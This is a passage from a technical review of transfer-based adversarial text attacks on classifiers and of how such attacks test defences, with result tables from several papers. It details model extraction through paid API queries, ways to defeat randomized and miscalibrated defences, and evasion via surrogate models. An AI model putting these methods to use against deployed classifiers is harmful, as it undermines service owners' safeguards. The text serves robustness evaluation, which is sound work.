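Chrabąszcz, Lorenc and Seweryn (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs Robustness in Less Resourced Languages with Proxy Models*, took the ranking from a small proxy model, a Polish RoBERTa fine-tuned for several tasks, including sentiment, cyberbullying and unfair contract clauses. They ranked the words of each text by SHAP, made fixed kinds of edits to the one to ten highest-ranked words, and gave the edited texts to Bielik (a Polish language model), Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Unlike in TF-Attack, no model helped choose the edits, so they weren't fitted to a source model.

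Replacing letters with similar-looking characters, as a faulty text scanner might, turned 2.9% to 48.8% of the models' correct answers into errors, depending on the model and dataset. Replacing words with related words from a Polish dictionary turned 1.3% to 30.7% into errors, and was less effective than replacing letters in all 15 combinations of model and dataset.

On cyberbullying, the scanning errors fooled the proxy about 2% of the time, averaged over several ways of ranking the words, but they fooled Mistral 36.8% of the time and Bielik 48.8%. An attack that kept only texts that fooled the proxy would have discarded nearly all of those that fooled the other two models.

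It is unclear how much the proxy's ranking contributed. Chrabąszcz and colleagues report a comparison of ranked words with random ones only for the small models, where SHAP did clearly better. They acknowledge that the large models' own rankings could differ. Some of the large models were also unreliable to begin with. Llama classified only 45% of the contract clauses correctly, with two classes to choose from, and omitting accent marks changed 21.9% of those correct answers.

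### Copying the victim first

An attacker can also train a source model to copy the victim's answers, which is called model extraction. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and Parikh (2019) found that they could copy a fine-tuned BERT by sending it random sequences of words, with some adjustments for the task. The copy cost a few hundred dollars in query fees and was only slightly worse than the original.

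He and colleagues built their attacks on such copies. They estimated that copying a classifier would cost $7.10 to $520 at Google's prices, for 7,098 to 520,000 queries. On AG News, they used 112,000 queries about other news articles, and the copy reached 90.5% accuracy, compared with the victim's 94.5%.

They then ran several attacks on the same copy and tested the resulting texts on the victim. On AG News, the victim misclassified 18.5% of TextFooler's texts, 25.6% of DeepWordBug's and 47.5% of those from the attack that ranks words by gradient and misspells them. Changing only the attack therefore more than doubled the rate. DeepWordBug also misspells words, so the kind of edit can't be the only reason for the differences. The attacks may also have changed different numbers of words.

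Training the copy on five times as many queries raised the three rates to 24.9%, 35.3% and 53.6%. He and colleagues attribute this to the copy imitating the victim more closely. The extra queries helped on three of the four datasets but made almost no difference on Trustpilot reviews. The researchers didn't check whether the better copies also ranked words more as the victim did. The copies may have become more like the victim in their word rankings, their reactions to the altered words, their overall decision boundary, or all three.

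A service can make copying harder by returning only a label, without a confidence score. On AG News, this lowered the transfer rate from 47.5% to 33.0%, but the copy's accuracy hardly changed.

### Queries, changed words and meaning

The attacks differ in which model judges the altered text, and this largely determines how many queries they need.

| Attack | Where the word order comes from | What judges the altered text | Queries to the model it is meant to fool |
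|---|---|---|---|
| TF-Attack, replayed | ChatGPT | The source model | None |
| Replacement rules | Average effects on six models | Nothing | None |
| Proxy attack on Polish texts | A small RoBERTa | Nothing | None |
| SEP-Attack | Four surrogates | The same surrogates | Up to 10 per text |
| Extracted copy | The copy | The copy | 7,098 to 520,000 in advance |
| Explain2Attack | A selector trained on similar texts | The victim | Fewer than TextFooler, but still many per text |

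Extracting a copy of the victim saves queries only for an attacker with many texts. The 112,000 queries used to extract a copy for AG News would be enough to attack about 630 news items directly with PWWS. TF-Attack needs no queries to a replay target, but it uses its source model heavily. Li and colleagues report an average of 123 seconds per text on LLaMA, compared with 1,126 for BERT-Attack.

Query limits can also make direct attacks look weak. Liu and colleagues report that TextFooler fooled BERT on only 7.1% of IMDB reviews, while SEP-Attack fooled it on 99.1%. But they limited TextFooler to 100 queries, which isn't enough to score all the words in an average IMDB review, let alone test substitutes.

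Success rates depend just as much on how many words an attack may change. In Yuan and colleagues' own test, their rules fooled an LSTM on 75.9% of AG News texts, with up to 30% of the words changed. In Liu and colleagues' test, the same method succeeded only 23.5% of the time, but that test used a different ensemble and probably a tighter limit. Liu and colleagues describe their distance only as a measure of the level of perturbation. If it is the share of words changed, that share is at most 15% in any finished text. They report neither the average modification rate nor a similarity score.

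In attacks on LLaMA, TF-Attack changed an average of 9.9% of the words in IMDB reviews, about the same as BERT-Attack. That figure may understate the change, because a misspelling and a new sentence structure don't count in the same way as a replaced word.

Li and colleagues also asked ten crowd workers to judge a sample of the successful texts. The workers chose the correct label 88% of the time for the original IMDB reviews and 79% for the altered versions. For short film reviews, the figures were 93% and 87%. TF-Attack's texts kept their label more often than BERT-Attack's on one entailment dataset (91% and 82%) and slightly less often on the other (76% and 78%). So a modest share of the apparent successes may be texts whose correct label had changed or become unclear.

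The other attacks give less assurance that their changes preserve meaning. Yuan and colleagues restricted their substitutes to dictionary synonyms, yet one of the news items that fooled all 63 models refers to "Chairman Bush" instead of "President Bush". In one published example, SEP-Attack changes a film review's "engaging" story to an "implicate" story and its "good" performances to "adequate" ones. A person reading the altered review might well rate the film lower too.

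## What transferred attacks can show about a defence

Researchers can test a defended classifier with adversarial texts in two ways. In a static test, they build the texts once on another model and use the same set on every classifier in the comparison. In a direct test, they build new texts against each classifier. Si, Zhang and colleagues (2020) drew this distinction in *Better Robustness by More Coverage* because researchers had used both methods and some didn't specify which. They had to email some of those researchers to find out.

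The choice can decide whether a model looks robust. Suppose a classifier labels 95% of unaltered film reviews correctly. In the BERT-Attack replays, texts built on BERT succeeded against LLaMA 8.7% of the time, and texts built on LLaMA itself succeeded 86.1% of the time. If these are shares of the correctly classified reviews, the classifier's accuracy under attack is

static test: 0.95 × (1 − 0.087) = 86.7%

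direct test: 0.95 × (1 − 0.861) = 13.2%

The 95% is the only assumed figure. Someone who ran only the static test would report a loss of about eight percentage points and miss the other 74.

A static test measures the classifier's accuracy against an attacker who can't query it and uses that source model. It also sets an upper limit on accuracy against stronger attackers, because anyone who can query the classifier can also submit the replayed texts. Low accuracy is therefore strong evidence of weakness, but high accuracy is only weak evidence of robustness, since stronger attackers may do better.

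### A new random seed is enough to pass

Si and colleagues showed that a model can do well on a static test without any defence. They fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on film reviews, built adversarial texts on each, and then fine-tuned two more copies of each model with new random seeds and no defence. The table shows accuracy in percent on 488 IMDB reviews.

| Classifier | Unaltered | PWWS, static | PWWS, direct | TextFooler, static | TextFooler, direct |
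|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, source of the static texts | 97.3 | 23.4 | 23.4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| BERT, first new copy | 96.7 | 69.9 | 25.6 | 76.6 | 1.6 |
| BERT, second new copy | 97.1 | 65.8 | 30.1 | 76.2 | 2.5 |
| RoBERTa, source of the static texts | 97.8 | 16.0 | 16.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| RoBERTa, first new copy | 97.5 | 65.6 | 27.5 | 77.5 | 3.5 |
| RoBERTa, second new copy | 97.3 | 73.4 | 17.2 | 76.6 | 2.9 |

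Retraining BERT with a different random seed raised its accuracy on a fixed set of TextFooler's adversarial texts from 3.5% to more than 76%. Attacking the retrained models directly lowered their accuracy to 1.6% and 2.5%. If a researcher had added a useless defence during retraining, it would have appeared to raise accuracy on the fixed texts by more than 70 points.

These figures also give a rough base rate for transfer between copies of the same model. TextFooler's texts lowered the source BERT's accuracy by 93.9 points and that of the two new copies by 20.1 and 20.9 points, so about 21% to 22% of the texts that fooled the source also fooled a copy. In the BERT-Attack matrix, texts built on BERT fooled a CNN 19.8% of the time and an LSTM 19.4% of the time. The comparison is loose because the attacks differ, but on long reviews a second BERT seems to resist texts built on the first about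 as well as a different kind of network does. Most of the drop in that matrix between fooling the source model and fooling another model could therefore occur without any difference in design. Transfer to LLaMA was lower, at 8.7%, so design or LLaMA's own resistance may also play a part.

The base rate depends heavily on the task. On SST-2, a set of single sentences from film reviews, the same calculation gives 52% to 53% for TextFooler on BERT.

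On IMDB, TextFooler is a stronger attack than PWWS in a direct test but a weaker one in a static test. As in the earlier replay experiments, heavier changes seem to transfer better. TextFooler changed about 10% of the words to fool a BERT classifier, while PWWS changed about 24%.

### Benchmarks made of texts that transferred

Keeping only adversarial texts that fool more than one model makes a static test harder. AdvGLUE, a 2021 benchmark, selected its texts this way, and Li and colleagues cite it in the *TF-Attack* paper as a showcase for transferability. The filter removes texts that exploit a quirk of one trained copy of a model, so retraining with a new random seed should improve performance on the test much less.

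The filter also changes what a score means. Because failed attacks have been removed, a score of 60% on such a benchmark doesn't mean that attacks fool the model 40% of the time. The test is harder for models that resemble those used in the filter. The texts also stay fixed as models change, so a current model can score well and still fail under a new attack. The benchmark may even have been in the model's training data.

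Keeping only the texts that transfer can also raise the share of invalid ones. Suppose 1,000 texts fool a source model, and in 100 of them the edits have changed the correct answer. A good second model will give the new answer on all 100, and each will count as a transfer. If 20% of the other 900 also fool the second model, the benchmark keeps 280 texts, and 36% of them have the wrong label, compared with 10% before filtering. For the benchmark to be usable, people have to check the labels after filtering.

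### Noise in the importance scores

Some defences leave the classifier's decisions almost unchanged but disrupt the information an attacker uses to rank words. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations*, Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) propose AdvFooler, which adds a little random noise to the internal representation at every layer each time the classifier reads a text. They prove that, for small noise, a word's importance score becomes normally distributed around its original value, with a spread that grows with the amount of noise and the model's sensitivity to it. In one news item, adding the noise changed the top-ranked word from "Airlines" to "Yesterday".

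On IMDB reviews, the noise lowered TextFooler's success against BERT from 87.2% to 47.3% and raised the average number of queries from 439 to 2,759. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell by a quarter of a percentage point. The noise helped less on AG News, where TextFooler's success fell from 60.9% to 45.9%.

An attacker can average out the noise by repeating each query. As an invented example, suppose the true scores of two words differ by 0.05, and the noise in each answer has a standard deviation of 0.05. The difference between two noisy answers then has a standard deviation of 0.05 × √2 = 0.071, and the attacker puts the words in the wrong order 24% of the time. Averaging 16 repeats of every query cuts the standard deviation to a quarter and the error rate to about 0.2%. For a review of 215 words, the ranking step would then take 3,456 queries instead of 216. Hoang and colleagues acknowledge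 that an attacker who repeats queries would recover roughly the original scores, but they didn't test such an attacker, or one who transfers texts from another model.

Transferred texts should get around much of this defence. The attacker searches for them on another model, so the noise can't disrupt the search and has an effect only when the defended classifier processes the finished text. Hoang and colleagues choose the noise level so that accuracy on ordinary texts drops by at most one point, so the noise rarely changes a high-confidence prediction. A text that fools an undefended copy by a wide margin should therefore usually fool the noisy version too. For texts that have only just crossed the decision boundary, the outcome would depend partly on chance.

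Randomness also makes success harder to define, since the same text may fool the classifier on one try and not the next. In one experiment, Hoang and colleagues submitted each supposed adversarial text five times and used the most common answer as the result. This is stricter than counting the first error as a success, and other evaluations of randomized defences should do something similar.

### Several expert heads

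SHIELD, a defence from 2022, gives a classifier several final layers, called expert heads, and combines their answers partly at random. If the combination changes between queries, it disturbs the attacker's ranking of words by importance, much as noise does. Suppose one mixture of heads gives a review a positive score of 0.93 and another gives it 0.88. An attacker who gets the first mixture for the full review and the second after deleting a word will record an importance score of 0.05 for that word, even if deleting it changes neither mixture's score.

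### Hidden and distorted confidence

A service can also return only a label. Deleting one word seldom changes the label, so nearly every word would appear equally unimportant and the attack could not rank them. Attackers can instead start from a heavily altered text that already fools the classifier and move it back toward the original for as long as the answer stays wrong. In Hoang and colleagues' tests, an attack of this kind succeeded against undefended BERT 38.1% of the time, apparently on AG News. TextFooler, which had access to confidence scores, succeeded 60.9% of the time on AG News.

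Under a tight query limit, the label-only methods can do better than score-based ones. Liu and colleagues, who allowed 100 queries per text, report that two label-only methods fooled BERT on 26.1% and 27.8% of IMDB reviews, compared with 7.1% for TextFooler, which uses scores. Hiding the scores forces some attacks to use more queries, but it doesn't hinder an attacker who submits only finished texts.

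A classifier can return its confidence and still conceal the importance of words, if the confidence is extreme enough. Raina, Tan and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness*, demonstrated this with a number called the temperature, T. The classifier divides its logits by T before it converts them into probabilities:

P(c) = e^(l(c)/T) / Σ e^(l(j)/T)

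Here l(c) is the logit for class c, and the sum runs over all classes. A temperature far below 1 pushes the top probability toward 1 without changing which class the classifier picks. Raina and colleagues applied such a temperature to DeBERTa, a relative of BERT, on short film reviews. The table shows accuracy in percent under four attacks. BAE is a word attack that, like BERT-Attack, gets its substitutes from BERT.

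| Attack | Ordinary classifier | Same classifier, overconfident | Overconfident, after the attacker recalibrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAE | 31.4 | 37.7 | 31.4 |
| TextFooler | 17.8 | 54.4 | 17.8 |
| PWWS | 20.4 | 59.3 | 20.5 |
| DeepWordBug | 20.1 | 65.6 | 21.6 |

Accuracy under TextFooler tripled even though the classifier's answer to any given text stayed the same. An attacker can recalibrate the classifier by using labeled examples to find the temperature at which its confidence best matches how often it is right. When the attacker builds texts using the rescaled outputs and submits them to the original classifier, the apparent robustness disappears.

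Raina and colleagues explain that an overconfident model gives the attacker too narrow a range of scores to guide the search. With two classes, high confidence shrinks importance scores but doesn't reorder them, so the search probably fails because of rounding. In a common 32-bit number format, the correct label's probability rounds to exactly 1 once the margin exceeds about 17. Suppose the margin is 8 and deleting a word lowers it to 7. At a temperature of 0.1, the margins become 80 and 70, both probabilities round to 1, and the word's importance score is zero. The same rounding hides the effect of substitute words, so the attacker has no score differences to choose between them.

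Developers can accidentally make a classifier look more robust than it is. One form of adversarial training, which trains a classifier on altered texts, also rescales the gradients at each step. Raina and colleagues found that this rescaling made the classifier assign almost all the probability to a single answer for every text. Its accuracy under the TextFooler attack appeared to be 56.5%, but after recalibration it was 18.4%, about the same as with no defence.

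They also built adversarial texts on the ordinary classifier and transferred them to this one. The texts lowered its accuracy, but less than recalibration did. Transfer therefore showed that part of the defended model's apparent robustness was illusory, and it has the advantage of not needing that model's logits.

Raising the temperature during training, rather than afterward, did bring a lasting improvement. It forces the classifier to learn larger margins, which an attacker can't remove by rescaling. With a training temperature of 200, DeBERTa's accuracy under TextFooler, measured after recalibration, rose from 18.8% to 26.8%, a much smaller gain than the illusory one.

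### When a transferred attack beats a direct one

An attacker with direct access can do everything that a transfer-based attacker can, including submitting texts built on other models. A well-run direct attack should therefore succeed at least as often. If a transferred attack does better, the direct attack failed to find adversarial texts that exist. The defence may have misdirected the search, or the experimenters may have allowed too few queries or set too strict a limit on changes.

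Liu and colleagues ran this comparison on two defended versions of BERT, one using SHIELD and the other adversarially trained with texts from HotFlip, an attack that uses gradients to choose its edits. The table gives success rates in percent. BBA uses the victim model's confidence scores, HQA-Attack uses only its labels, and SEP-Attack builds its texts using four other models.

| Attack | Queries allowed | BERT, AG News | BERT, IMDB | SHIELD, AG News | SHIELD, IMDB | HotFlip-trained, AG News | HotFlip-trained, IMDB |
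|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 100 | 18.8 | 7.1 | 19.8 | 4.1 | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| BBA | 100 | 40.5 | 45.4 | 39.2 | 37.8 | 30.0 | 45.2 |
| HQA-Attack | 100 | 33.0 | 27.8 | 41.6 | 24.4 | 29.1 | 24.3 |
| SEP-Attack | 10 | 58.8 | 99.1 | 47.1 | 97.9 | 33.3 | 85.4 |

On IMDB, SEP-Attack fooled SHIELD on 97.9% of reviews, while the best query-based attack fooled it on 37.8%. The low success of the query-based attacks is therefore not evidence that SHIELD is robust. It isn't evidence that SHIELD misled them either, because the gap is nearly as large on BERT without any defence (99.1% and 45.4%). The limit of 100 queries probably explains most of the gap.

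Comparing each defence with undefended BERT is more informative. SHIELD lowered SEP-Attack's success by 11.7 points on AG News and 1.2 points on IMDB, though with 500 test reviews the IMDB drop could be chance. HotFlip training lowered it by 25.5 and 13.7 points. SEP-Attack searches on other models, so misleading scores from the victim can't affect its search. These reductions are therefore better evidence that the classifier itself changed, and they favour HotFlip training. They don't measure that change exactly, because SEP-Attack makes ten attempts per text, which gives it extra chances against a classifier that behaves randomly.

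Testing whether SHIELD misleads attackers would require repeating the direct attacks with several thousand queries per text on BERT with and without SHIELD. If the success rate rose to around 90% on undefended BERT but stayed low with SHIELD, while transferred texts kept fooling both, SHIELD would be preventing the search from finding weaknesses that are still there.

### Adversarial training and attacks from other sources

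Li and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA classifiers on their original training data plus texts from TF-Attack, then attacked the classifiers again. The arrows show the change from before to after this training, in percent.

| Dataset | Accuracy, unaltered texts | Attack success rate | Words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 97.4 → 95.9 | 81.3 → 65.7 | 8.5 → 12.3 |
| IMDB | 97.2 → 95.5 | 86.1 → 70.2 | 4.6 → 7.3 |
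| AG News | 95.3 → 85.1 | 77.1 → 75.3 | 15.3 → 23.3 |
| Short film reviews | 95.9 → 91.7 | 83.2 → 71.8 | 11.1 → 14.6 |
| SST-2 | 97.1 → 92.2 | 89.7 → 68.6 | 14.3 → 16.8 |

On IMDB, the training made the classifier harder to attack and lowered its accuracy by less than two points. On AG News, the attack succeeded almost as often as before and accuracy fell by ten points, although Li and colleagues write that the training barely affected accuracy on any dataset. If the success rate is a share of correctly classified texts, the classifier labelled about 22% of all AG News texts correctly under attack before the training and 21% after it.

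These appear to be direct tests with the attack that produced the training texts. Li and colleagues report no tests with other attacks, and other results suggest that protection against one attack often doesn't extend to others. Abad Rocamora and colleagues trained BERT on SST-2 with their character attack, Charmer, limited to a single edit. Charmer's success rate under the same limit fell from 64.0% to 20.3%, while TextFooler's stayed at about 95%. Training with a token-level attack instead lowered TextFooler's success rate to 71.4% and, if anything, raised Charmer's.

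Raina and colleagues found that protection carried over a little more. Training DeBERTa on DeepWordBug's misspellings raised its accuracy under that attack from 20.1% to 37.4%, and its accuracy under the three word-level attacks by three to six points. The HotFlip-trained BERT resisted SEP-Attack better than ordinary BERT did, though its training did not include SEP-Attack. Training against one source of attacks can therefore give some protection against another, but the amount has to be measured each time. Measuring it for the TF-Attack classifiers would mean attacking them with TextFooler, a character attack, and texts transferred from models that had no adversarial training.

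A static test could easily overstate the benefit of adversarial training. Si and colleagues report that after ordinary adversarial training, BERT and RoBERTa did well on static texts but poorly in direct tests. On IMDB, BERT's accuracy under a direct TextFooler attack rose only from 1.6% to 3.1%. On AG News, RoBERTa's accuracy under the same attack rose more, from 25.5% to 44.6%. In the *TF-Attack* paper, by contrast, training helped on IMDB and failed on AG News. The two papers used different models and attacks, and neither explains why the dataset matters so much.

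Si and colleagues got better results by also training on blends of two texts, made by averaging the texts' internal representations and labels. When TextFooler was run directly against RoBERTa on IMDB, the best version of this training raised the model's accuracy from 6.4% to 51.8%.

### What a robustness report should contain

The most important test is a direct attack by someone who knows about the defence and adapts to it. The attacker averages repeated queries if the classifier is randomised, recalibrates it if its confidence is extreme, and uses a label-only search if it hides its scores. Raina and colleagues urge researchers to recalibrate in every evaluation, because a developer may not know that training has made a model overconfident.

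Tests of a defence also shouldn't limit the attacker to rules that suit the defence. Abad Rocamora and colleagues tested a defence that gives words with similar spellings the same encoding. Its designers assumed an attacker who alters each word at most once, leaves first and last letters and short words alone, and uses only lowercase English letters. Under these rules, the Charmer attack succeeded 0.96% of the time. Removing only the lowercase rule raised its success rate to 98.1%, and removing all the rules raised it to 100%.

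Static tests are still worth running as a check on the direct test, using texts from several source models that differ in architecture and tokenization. Texts built against a single model make that model look fragile and most others look robust. One source should be a retrained copy of the undefended classifier, to provide the base transfer rate. If a defended BERT scored 77% on TextFooler's static IMDB texts, it would have gained no more than Si and colleagues did by retraining BERT with a new seed.

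Reports of attack results should state how many queries were allowed and how many were used. In Hoang and colleagues' test, which allowed 50 queries per word, TextFooler fooled BERT on 87.2% of IMDB reviews. Under Liu and colleagues' limit of 100 queries per review, it fooled BERT on only 7.1%, though the tests also differed in other ways.

The modification rate should be reported with each success rate, because a defence can work by forcing the attacker to change more words. After RoBERTa was trained on blended examples, PWWS had to replace an average of 59.7% of the words in an IMDB review to fool it, up from 37.5%. At that rate, many of the altered reviews may no longer express the original opinion.

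People therefore have to read a sample of both the altered and the unaltered texts. On one of Li and colleagues' entailment datasets, 76% to 78% of the altered pairs kept their label, but the workers chose the official label for only 85% of the original pairs. Without the second figure, the first would suggest a serious loss of meaning.
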